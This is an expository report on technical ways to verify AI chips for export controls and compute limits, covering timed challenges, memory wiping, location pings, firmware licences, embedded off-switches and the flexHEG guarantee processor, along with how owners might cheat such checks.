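If a device completes W operations in t seconds, its speed is at least W/t. It could be much faster, because the owner can finish early and wait before replying. A timed test can therefore expose a chip that is slower than declared but not one that is faster, no matter how well designed the task is. This makes timed tests better suited to enforcing export controls than to enforcing a cap on computing power, which requires other evidence that a slow chip could not run faster.

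| Quantity tested | What a correct and prompt answer proves | What the owner can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least this much computing power took part | More power held in reserve |
| Memory | At least this much memory holds the verifier's data | More memory than the verifier knows about |
| Distance | The answering device is no further away than this | Where it is within that distance |

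If the verifier knows a chip's total memory, a lower bound on the memory filled with test data also gives an upper bound on the memory left for other uses. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If a test shows that it is holding 140 gigabytes of the verifier's random data, at most one gigabyte is left for anything else. The verifier has to get the total from the maker's specification or an inspection of the board. An owner who declared an H200 as an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, could store 80 gigabytes of test data and keep 61 free.

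### Speed and model

Matrix multiplication is the obvious benchmark for an AI chip because it makes up most of the computation in training and running large models. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a version in which the verifier derives two matrices from a fresh random number and has the chip multiply them.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations, which is 8.8 trillion if n is 16,384. An H100 would need about 9 milliseconds at its peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second. Its predecessor, the A100, peaks at 312 trillion and would need about 28 milliseconds. Real chips fall short of their peak rates and networks add delays, so the verifier might ask for a hundred multiplications in a row, which would widen the gap between the two chips to nearly two seconds.

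The verifier can use Freivalds' algorithm to check whether C equals A × B. It picks a random column of numbers x and compares Cx with A(Bx), allowing for small rounding errors. This takes about 5,500 times fewer operations than the multiplication. Each round misses a wrong product at most half the time, so the five rounds used in the study leave at most a 3% chance of a miss. The product takes up about a gigabyte, and sending it could take longer than computing it. The chip could instead send a hash of the product by the deadline and the full product afterwards.

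An owner could beat this test by pooling weaker chips. For example, four A100s sharing the multiplications could match one H100. The verifier can make pooling harder by testing every declared chip at the same moment, so that none is free to help another. Simultaneous testing also catches an owner who declares the same chips at two sites, if both sites must answer at once, but it doesn't catch an owner who has spare undeclared chips.

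A verifiable delay function is a calculation that extra chips cannot speed up, because each step depends on the previous result. The device repeatedly squares a large number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another large number. In tests on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU, batches of these calculations took very consistent times. However, an ordinary server processor can also do them quickly, so a prompt answer is weak evidence that an accelerator produced it.

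The same study tried puzzles in which the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. The solving time depends heavily on luck and follows an exponential distribution. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier would have to average about 400 puzzles to estimate a chip's speed to within 5%. The puzzles took longer when the T4 was also running a language model, and longer still with a bigger model, so they could help show whether a chip is busy with other work. The study presents all its measurements as rough indicators and does not claim that they would withstand a determined cheat.

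The study also proposes scrambling the stored test data using the rounding differences between GPU models, so that a different model would get the wrong answer. An owner might reproduce the declared model's rounding in software on the wrong chip, but this would take extra time.

### Timing a program that checks itself

A deadline can also help show which program a chip is running. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a program for the A100 that calculates a checksum of its own code. The verifier's challenge determines the order in which the program reads the code, so nobody can prepare the answer beforehand. An altered program will either return the wrong checksum or need extra instructions to conceal the change. Calculating the checksum keeps all 108 of the chip's compute units busy, which should leave no spare time for those instructions.

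The unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They then added one instruction that did nothing but ran in each of the program's 100,000 loops. The shortest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just past the deadline.

This result is impressive for a chip whose maker publishes little about its instructions, but it comes from a version with a known gap. An attacker could run an altered copy of the program while calculating the checksum from an intact copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the full design makes the program rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. The A100 can't load the rewritten instructions fast enough, which leaves some of its capacity idle, and an attacker could use that capacity.

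| Version of the program | Time on the A100 | Share of peak performance | Time for an AMD server to work out the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.49 s | 99% | 22 s |
| With rewriting | 0.13 s | 75% | 10 s |
| With rewriting, idle time filled | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

Filling the idle time restored full performance but made checking impractically slow. None of the three versions had all three of the properties needed: sensitivity, protection against copying and quick checking. Ivanov and colleagues believe that Nvidia could use its knowledge of the hardware to solve the problem, perhaps by adding one instruction to clear the chip's instruction store.

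Even a perfect version of SAGE would rest on assumptions that suit a customer better than a regulator. The verifier has to know the chip's clock speed. The added instruction slowed the check by about 3.6 milliseconds on average, but an owner who ran the chip 1% faster than declared would save 4.9 milliseconds, enough to hide the delay. The timer also has to be close to the GPU, so SAGE puts it in a protected program on the server's Intel processor and assumes that no one physically attacks that processor. TEE.fail later showed that such attacks can be cheap.

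A long calculation also gives an owner time to send the work to a better chip elsewhere. If a newer accelerator could produce the same checksum in half the time, it would save about a quarter of a second, enough for a signal to travel halfway round the world and back. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the calculation until the time saved is less than the network delay. Later designs replace the single long calculation with many very short challenges.

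### Leaving no room in memory

A program needs somewhere to be stored, so another approach is to account for all of a device's memory. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, did this on a small ARM computer board with an algorithm called MULTIPASS. It treats the contents of memory, v₀ to v_d, as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates

(v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d,

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. The verifier picks x and the random values that generate the numbers s, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. Changing any word of memory almost certainly changes the result.

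Malicious code could survive only by moving to slower memory outside the area being checked and returning later. MULTIPASS scans the area hundreds of times in a scrambled order, so the delays from these moves accumulate. Doku and Dinda scanned 192 kilobytes 500 times, which took 9.59 seconds with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Moving a single word to the board's main memory on each pass added about 4,000 microseconds, or more than 20 standard deviations. Moving it to a faster location added about 1,000 microseconds, or more than five standard deviations. With 50 runs of each kind, two of their three statistical rules made no mistakes, and the third wrongly flagged 9% of clean runs in one comparison.

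The evidence for larger memories is weaker. One scan of the board's 4 gigabytes took about 28 minutes. Doku and Dinda report that a single disk access delayed it by more than 200 standard deviations, yet one of their two statistical tests found no significant difference, so the experiment needs repeating. The calculation is deliberately serial, so a GPU's thousands of parallel circuits could not speed up a single scan. A GPU version would have to divide the memory among many simultaneous scans without leaving idle circuits that a cheat could use. The board also needed a fixed clock speed, inactive peripherals and a connection with very steady timing.

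Erasing an AI chip's memory may be easier than checking what is in it. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), the idea dates from 2010, when Perito and Tsudik proposed sending a device as much fresh random data as its memory could hold. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that can reproduce all of it must have overwritten everything else. The verifier then asks for the contents of random positions.

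If an owner secretly keeps a fraction f of the memory for something else, the chance of answering r random questions correctly is about (1 − f)^r. If the owner of an H200 withholds one of its 141 gigabytes, 421 questions give the verifier a 95% chance of detecting it. Ten thousand questions, which take ten seconds at a millisecond each, give the same chance of detecting 42 withheld megabytes.

The owner could still pass if a second device, the helper, stored the data and supplied the answers. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proves that no protocol can guarantee erasure unless the helper is some minimum distance away. Early protocols assumed that the device being tested was isolated, which in practice could mean jamming its radio signals or putting it in a metal cage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc,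 Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces isolation with a time limit on each question and proves that its protocols are secure as long as the helper is too far away to reply in time.

### Wiping an H200

The engineering company Amodo Design has tried one of these protocols on H200s. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, explains why the team didn't send all the random data over a network. A large rack of accelerators might have 500 terabytes of storage, which would take two to three hours to fill at 400 gigabits a second. Instead, the verifier sends a short seed, from which the device calculates the data.

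This creates a new way to cheat, because the owner could throw the data away and recalculate whatever the verifier asks for. To prevent it, the protocol arranges the data as a network of labels, each calculated from earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k)),

where H is a hash function, p₁ to p_k are the earlier positions that feed into position n, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. To recover a missing label, the device must first recover those it depends on. The device discards labels that would be easy to recalculate and stores only the difficult ones.

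The protocol is secure if q, the number of hashes a cheat can calculate before the deadline, is less than γ, the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing label. The team's processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second, and they assumed a deadline of one millisecond, so q was 40,900. The design requires γ to be a power of two, so the smallest secure value is 65,536.

Most of the computation goes into labels that the device later discards. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) as a single network would take 61 hours, because storing about 4.4 billion labels requires 9.1 trillion calculations. Splitting the memory into smaller networks, each just large enough to keep γ above q, made this much faster. From those measurements, samdorey estimates that wiping one compute tray of a GB200 system, which contains several of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, would take about 43 minutes, excluding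 its disks.

With disks, the estimate rises to more than 24 hours. The team's one-terabyte drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes a second. A GB200 tray could have 15 terabytes of storage. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the time, and a regime could also require owners to keep disks outside the trays. Both GB200 estimates are extrapolations, and the team corrected an earlier set of results that left out part of the security requirement.

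Some memory has to survive the wipe because it holds the operating system and drivers. The team hopes to keep this below one gibibyte in total. The device must wipe the rest all at once, or an owner could move data between disks or trays just ahead of the verifier. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey lists wiping it as an open problem.

### How short the deadline has to be

The millisecond deadline prevents a cheat from recalculating the answer but leaves more than enough time to fetch it from other memory. Reading ordinary server memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, and reading another server's memory over a fast network takes about 1 to 2 microseconds. A cheat could therefore fetch the answer from a neighbouring machine hundreds of times before the deadline. To prevent this, the verifier would have to wipe all the machines together or shorten the deadline to about a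 microsecond.

Shortening the deadline would also speed up the wipe. With a two-microsecond deadline, the same processor could calculate only about 82 hashes, so γ could be 128 instead of 65,536. By samdorey's rule of thumb, the number of calculations per stored label grows with the square of γ's logarithm, so this change would reduce that number by about four-fifths.

Such short times are hard to measure. Suppose that normal delays in the server and its network card vary by 2 microseconds (one standard deviation), and that fetching data from another server adds 1 microsecond. A single answer cannot reveal the difference, but if all the data were elsewhere, the average of 100 answers would exceed the normal average by five standard errors. If only 1% were elsewhere, the average would rise by 0.01 microseconds. To detect that with the same confidence, the verifier would need about a million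 answers and a normal average that didn't drift at all. A test this precise probably needs a device attached directly to the server.

Making the chip read a large block of data gives a wider margin. *Timing and Memory Telemetry* proposes a memory-intensive hash over random data in the GPU's own memory, with challenges at unpredictable times so that the owner can't move the data out between them. An H100 can read 10 gigabytes from its own memory in about 3 milliseconds. Fetching the same data would take about 150 milliseconds from the host server, or about 22 milliseconds from a neighbouring GPU over Nvidia's direct links. But a neighbouring GPU that holds the data can calculate the hash itself and send back only a few bytes, which removes most of this margin.

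### Distance and relays

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time between a question and its answer limits how far away the answering device can be. If the round trip takes t seconds, of which the device needs α to prepare its reply, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ c(t − α)/2,

where c is the speed of light. One millisecond corresponds to 150 kilometres and one microsecond to 150 metres. As *GDB* (2010) explains, a device can delay its answer and appear further away, but it can't appear closer if the questions are unpredictable. A prompt reply can prove that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur, but a slow one can't prove that it has left.

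This limit helps detect relays that can defeat attestation. Suppose an owner declares a chip in Kuala Lumpur but has shipped it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A small computer at the declared address forwards each nonce to Shenzhen and passes back a valid signature. Without timing the reply, the verifier can't detect the relay. But the round trip to Shenzhen adds nearly 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. If the verifier is near the declared address and allows only 5 milliseconds beyond the time needed for signing, the relayed answer will arrive too late.

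If the verifier allows 20 milliseconds for signing but the owner can get the chip to sign in 10, the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometres farther away than the verifier concludes. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this by keeping slow cryptography out of the timed part. In the classic design by Brands and Chaum, the device first commits to a string of secret random bits. The verifier then sends random bits one at a time, and the device immediately combines each with its next secret bit and returns the result. After the timed exchange, the device reveals the secret bits and signs a record of the exchange. A relay that guessed would be right half the time, so its chance of passing 40 rounds is about one in a trillion. An accelerator would probably need new firmware to do this, and the verifier would have to trust that the firmware doesn't send the secret bits to a relay in advance.

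A verifier can show that a device with the key is nearby by combining timing with a signature. Both are necessary because timing alone shows only that some device is nearby, and a device anywhere could produce the signature if it had the key. Even together, they don't prove that the chip is genuine, since the owner could have extracted the key and copied it to a cheap computer.

Timing is also too imprecise to distinguish one rack from the next. Light travels three metres and back in 20 nanoseconds, far less than the normal variation in a server's response time. To establish that the answer comes from the chip in front of them, inspectors would have to trace the cables, or disconnect the server from its network and query it with their own equipment. Partly for this reason, Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats physical security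 as a prerequisite, with guards and inspections to ensure that devices are wired correctly. The paper includes memory wiping as a supporting defence.

### Location verification

Export enforcement can tolerate much larger errors, since it often needs only to place a chip in the right country. The usual proposal relies on "landmark" servers at known locations. Each landmark sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and can be forged, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that the delay method has been demonstrated on H100s. The topology-certificate study used it to locate a B200.

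The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judges physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports, from an interview with Feldgoise, that the other methods fell short on security.

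CSET also compared the costs of pings and physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This strongly supports using pings as a first screen, although the results depend on the simulation's assumptions about smugglers. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". In an earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

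CSET expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections. Inspections would help because, although a prompt reply limits how far away a chip can be, a late or missing one could result from a smuggled chip, a congested network or a server that is switched off.

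Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest to a working system. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the software assesses location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia says it lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

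How much those delays prove depends on the chip. Where Fleet Intelligence supports attestation, a verifier could in principle tie a quick reply to a particular key. Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation on the H100, so a delay there only limits how far away the replying machine is, without identifying it. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A company whose own sales are under scrutiny would not suit that role.

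## Checking limits on speed, connections and total use

A timed challenge can prove that a chip is at least as fast as its owner declared, but it cannot rule out that the chip is faster. Tests of other limits have the same weakness, because an owner can stay within a limit during the test and exceed it afterwards. The verifier therefore needs evidence about whatever enforces the limit, which could be a signed report on the chip's fuses and firmware or a reading from a meter that the owner cannot reset. The verifier could also rely on a chip that stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run.

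### Where a limit can sit

The most permanent limits are in the circuit. If a die has no circuitry for fast links, software can't add it. But the verifier has to know that the factory built the chip as designed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways of checking this and concludes that none gives enough protection by itself.

Parts of a chip that the maker disables with fuses remain on the die, so someone who could edit a finished chip's circuit might re-enable them. This takes specialised laboratory equipment and separate work on each chip, so it is a poor way to unlock thousands of chips.

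Firmware is easier to change. If a chip checks signatures, only the maker, or someone who has stolen the maker's signing key, can write new firmware that it will accept. But an owner might reinstall an older signed version that lacks the limit, unless the chip has rollback protection, a permanent record of the oldest version it will accept. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes disrupt the signature check, so that the chip runs unapproved firmware.

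A limit enforced by the driver is the weakest kind, because the driver runs on the owner's server and the GPU's attestation report does not cover it. Firmware or the circuit can enforce a licence. The licence expires, so the chip stops working unless the owner renews it.

| Where the limit sits | Who could change it after sale | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Nobody, short of altering the die | Images of sample chips |
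| Fuses | Someone able to edit finished chips one at a time | Signed report of the fuse state |
| Firmware | The maker, or anyone with its signing key | Signed report of the firmware and the oldest version the chip accepts |
| Driver | The owner | Attestation of the server as well as the GPU |
| Licence | Whoever issues licences, at each renewal | Records of licences issued and used |

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

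A limit in firmware and drivers can fail without anyone breaking the cryptography. In February 2021, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card with a limit that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo had said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

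A month later Nvidia removed the limit by mistake. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the company released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and it had no expiry date.

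Some of the other restrictions still worked, including a check on the card's connection to the computer. Nvidia later put a revised limit on more cards, but by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that restored their full speed.

The limit depended on Nvidia never signing a driver that lacked it. When Nvidia released one by mistake, owners of every card the driver supported could get around the limit without paying anything or opening their computers. An AI chip regime that relied on signed firmware would face the same risk, and its opponents would have more to gain than miners did. The regime could require an inspector to sign each release, but it would also need a way to disable a bad release.

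### Export-version chips

Chipmakers create an export version by disabling enough of an existing design to get below the regulator's threshold. The H800, for example, has reduced link bandwidth. A verifier has to confirm that the chip is the export version and that the disabled parts are still disabled.

Attestation can help with both, since an Nvidia GPU's report covers its fuses, though only as hashes. If Nvidia approves measurements for both the full-speed and reduced versions, a pass shows only that the chip matches one of them. The regime would need the maker to state which measurements correspond to which cap, and would have to trust that statement.

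Even a verified cap may achieve little. An H100 with 114 compute units enabled has 86% as many as one with 132, so at the same clock speed an owner could make up the difference by buying 16% more chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. With that many chips in use, a flaw that let owners lift a firmware cap cheaply would matter far more than a laboratory technique for editing one die at a time.

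Permanent limits also cannot be adjusted when the law changes. In October 2023 the United States replaced its link bandwidth test with measures of computing performance, which brought the H800 under control despite its slower links. More recently it has shifted towards conditions on the sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a move from presumed denial to case-by-case review for chips just below the American frontier. Among other conditions, total shipments to China may not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to US users. Checking that condition requires an accurate count of chips rather than evidence about their speed.

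### Limits on which chips may be linked

A cap on all of a chip's connections slows permitted work as well as forbidden work. A more selective approach would let a chip exchange data at full speed within an approved group, called a pod, but only slowly with chips outside it. As Ansari recounts, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called Fixed Set, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper from the research organisation RAND. A related proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would keep traffic with chips outside the pod below 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second.

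Encryption could enforce the boundary. In the version that Petrie and Aarne describe, each chip has a trusted processor that handles its keys:

1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each processor asks the regulator for permission to communicate with the chips on its list. If the regulator agrees, it returns a signed approval with those chips' public keys. The approval can also set limits on bandwidth or time.
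3. The processor creates a random session key, encrypts it with each approved recipient's public key, and sends it to them.
4. The recipients recover the session key and use it to decrypt the data. A chip outside the group receives the same data but cannot read it.

The regulator gets a record of every cluster before it starts work. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links would use about 3% of its computing power. Dedicated circuits could reduce that. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the encryption would also help protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. Owners might therefore want it themselves.

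For efficiency, each sender in the scheme uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who compromises one recipient could read or forge the sender's messages. Network switches that do calculations on the data passing through them would also need trusted processors.

The more serious doubt is whether slow links would prevent a large training run. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, were spread across several countries and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If each exchange carried two bytes per parameter, or 20 gigabytes, it would take 20 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second, less than 1% of the interval. Frontier models are much larger, although the chips in a pod could share the transfer. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, and found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would block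 frontier training but permit other heavy computing. Until someone does that analysis, even perfect verification of the limit would not establish what the limit prevents.

### Licences that run down with use

Under a licensing scheme, a chip stays off unless someone has recently approved its use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that might run on existing chips after a firmware update. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.

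The chip checks that the identifier is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature is valid. It then permanently records the licence number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts down as it runs. It stops at zero and looks for another licence. This should be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip does not have to recognise what kind of work it is doing.

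Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use it up in

10^15 / (1.75 × 10^9) ≈ 571,000 seconds, or 6.6 days.

Over five years, each chip would need about 276 licences, and a site with 10,000 chips would need about 1,500 a day. This is manageable if the process is automated.

If the regulator discovers a forbidden training run and stops issuing licences just after every chip has started a new one, the site can still complete about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. That is more than twice the MIRI treaty draft's limit of 10^24. To keep the remaining work below that limit, each licence would have to last less than 2.9 days, or less than seven hours at a site with 100,000 chips. The owner also must not have a stockpile of unused licences, so Petrie suggests that the regulator require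 a signed report that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

The chip has to record which licences it has used, in a form that the owner cannot restore to an earlier state, and shorter licences mean more to record. Fuses suit this, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Restarting the chip also cancels whatever is left of the current licence. Alternatively, the chip could request permission each time it starts, with a random number in the request so that an old approval won't work. This needs no permanent record but makes the chip more dependent on the regulator.

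For chips already in use, the regulator would need proof that the owner had installed the new firmware and that the chip would refuse the old version. Otherwise the owner could pass the check and then reinstall the old version.

A clock-cycle allowance limits running time but only roughly limits work, since an idle chip can use up cycles as fast as a busy one. A cap on total computation needs a meter that counts operations. Kulp and colleagues noted that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory access and link traffic. But firmware can access these counters, and Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. Petrie suggests comparing several readings and cancelling the rest of the licence if they are inconsistent.

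Licences would make stolen chips nearly worthless, but a smuggled chip could keep running if its registered owner kept requesting its licences and forwarding them abroad. The regulator would therefore have to tie renewal to a location check or an inspection. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposed combining time-limited licences with circuits that prove a chip's location.

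### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Firmware licensing relies on one signature check and one counter, so an attacker who defeats either unlocks the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future accelerators, each with its own check and counter. Each block also does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops doing it when its allowance runs out.

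When the chip powers on, each block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a 128-bit random nonce, and the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the regulator, probably through the owner. The regulator signs a licence for each nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and adds the licensed amount to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation the block permits. A licence cannot be reused because the block's next nonce will be different. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, they would use 3.65 × 10^13 licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about one in 10^25.

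The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the budget is tight once designers add protection against electrical interference and against attackers who measure a circuit's power use to learn its secrets. The concern about interference is fair. The concern about secrets matters less for this design, because the blocks store only a public key. Even if each block had to be five times larger, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5% of the chip.

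An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them. Petrie wants this to be impractical even for a secret project with a billion dollars to spend and 10,000 or more chips to modify. To guard against a flaw in one type of block, a chip could include several types. Some might use a counter instead of random numbers, and others might use no cryptography. In one design without cryptography, the block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 bits that the block picks at random. Petrie estimates that an attacker who had seen every licence for five years would still need about a year of guessing to forge one.

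Spreading the blocks across the chip makes them harder to attack but also harder to inspect. Petrie recommends checking the layout for routes that bypass the blocks, then dissecting and imaging a sample of finished chips. A laboratory might manage that for a compact root of trust, but 10,000 blocks spread over an H100-sized die would take years of microscope time. Inspectors could image only some of the blocks and would have to rely on the maker's design for the rest.

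### The flexHEG guarantee processor

A licence can stop a chip but provides little information about what the chip has been doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add a separate guarantee processor to monitor the chip's data and check its work against agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne wrote flexHEG's technical design for ARIA, a British government research agency. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect flexHEG's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance.

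In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called the interlock. The guarantee processor can read and block this data. An enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, so the owner cannot simply wire around the interlock. The guarantee processor can be small and open to public inspection even if the accelerator's design is secret.

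To count the operations behind a model, the system has to follow results from chip to chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. FlexHEG avoids this by keeping a separate count for every chip:

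1. Each chip restarts with empty memory, a new session number and a count of zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock attaches the log of all the counts it knows.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already there, it keeps the higher count.
4. The total for a result is the sum of the counts in the log.

In the example, A's log ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, small enough to send with the much larger blocks of data that chips exchange in training.

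An owner could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, starting a new session and loading the model as if it were ordinary outside data. FlexHEG could require an auditor to approve outside data, or make the owner register a hash of it and wait before using it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a system stops at 10^26 operations and imposes a three-month wait. An owner trying to reach 10^27 would need ten sessions, and the waits between them would total more than two years.

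The weak point is counting the work done inside each chip. The interlock monitors what goes in and out, but it has to estimate the work in between from the chip's own counters, its instructions or its power use. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. That would catch an accelerator that returned false results, but not necessarily one that secretly did extra work.

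The quickest way to add an interlock might be to replace the network card, which already sits between a server and the rest of the data centre. Another company could make the card, so the accelerator's maker would not have to redesign its chip. A network card can monitor less traffic than an interlock inside the package, though, because data moving between chips in the same server doesn't pass through the card.

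An enclosure used to verify what a chip has done only needs to show evidence of tampering, but one used to guarantee what a chip will do must permanently disable the chip before an intruder can reach the controls. Enclosures that do this exist for small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found no public report of anyone defeating the best current models, although they think a state probably could. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat and technicians could not open the enclosure for repairs.

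### How close these designs are to use

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | No separate rating | Petrie: 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Existing H100 counters offer a cheap start |
| Embedded off-switches | Needs research and development | Petrie: years to design, then years to replace older chips |
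| Connection limits built into the chip | Speculative | Limits on cluster size outside the chip are nearer |
| FlexHEG built into the accelerator | Needs research and development | Petrie and Aarne: 3.7 to 7.9 years until it displaces older chips at the frontier |

Ansari uses "needs research and development" to describe a mechanism that is plausible but has no working prototype. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the most quoted development estimate. It estimates that developing adequate hardware security would take between 18 months and four years. According to Ansari, CNAS also estimated that enough of the new chips would take a further four years to spread. The total of five and a half to eight years is close to the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range.

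These periods start when leading chip companies commit to the work, so the technology is not due just because 18 months have passed since January 2024. Some parts of it have appeared. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that uses detailed power measurements, but this is much less than an interlock on the data path. Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between them, which a pod limit would need, but Nvidia added this to protect customers' data, not to restrict which chips an owner connects. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million to produce a flexHEG prototype that works in a realistic setting. That is about the price of 1,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting chip makers to cooperate.

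CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences on chips going to risky destinations, then making the hardware tamper-evident, and only later trying to make it tamper-proof. This seems the right order. A firmware licence could hinder a reseller within a year or so, though it would not stop a state.

### Objections to building limits into chips

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners might accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical cases and 5% if regulation required it. For 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, that means $3 million to $6 million, or $15 million at the higher rate. These percentages are design targets, and nobody has yet measured them on a finished accelerator. Governments could reward chip makers for adding the features. In a later primer, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features that would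 exempt exported chips from new restrictions. An exemption could be worth far more to a chip maker than the features cost.

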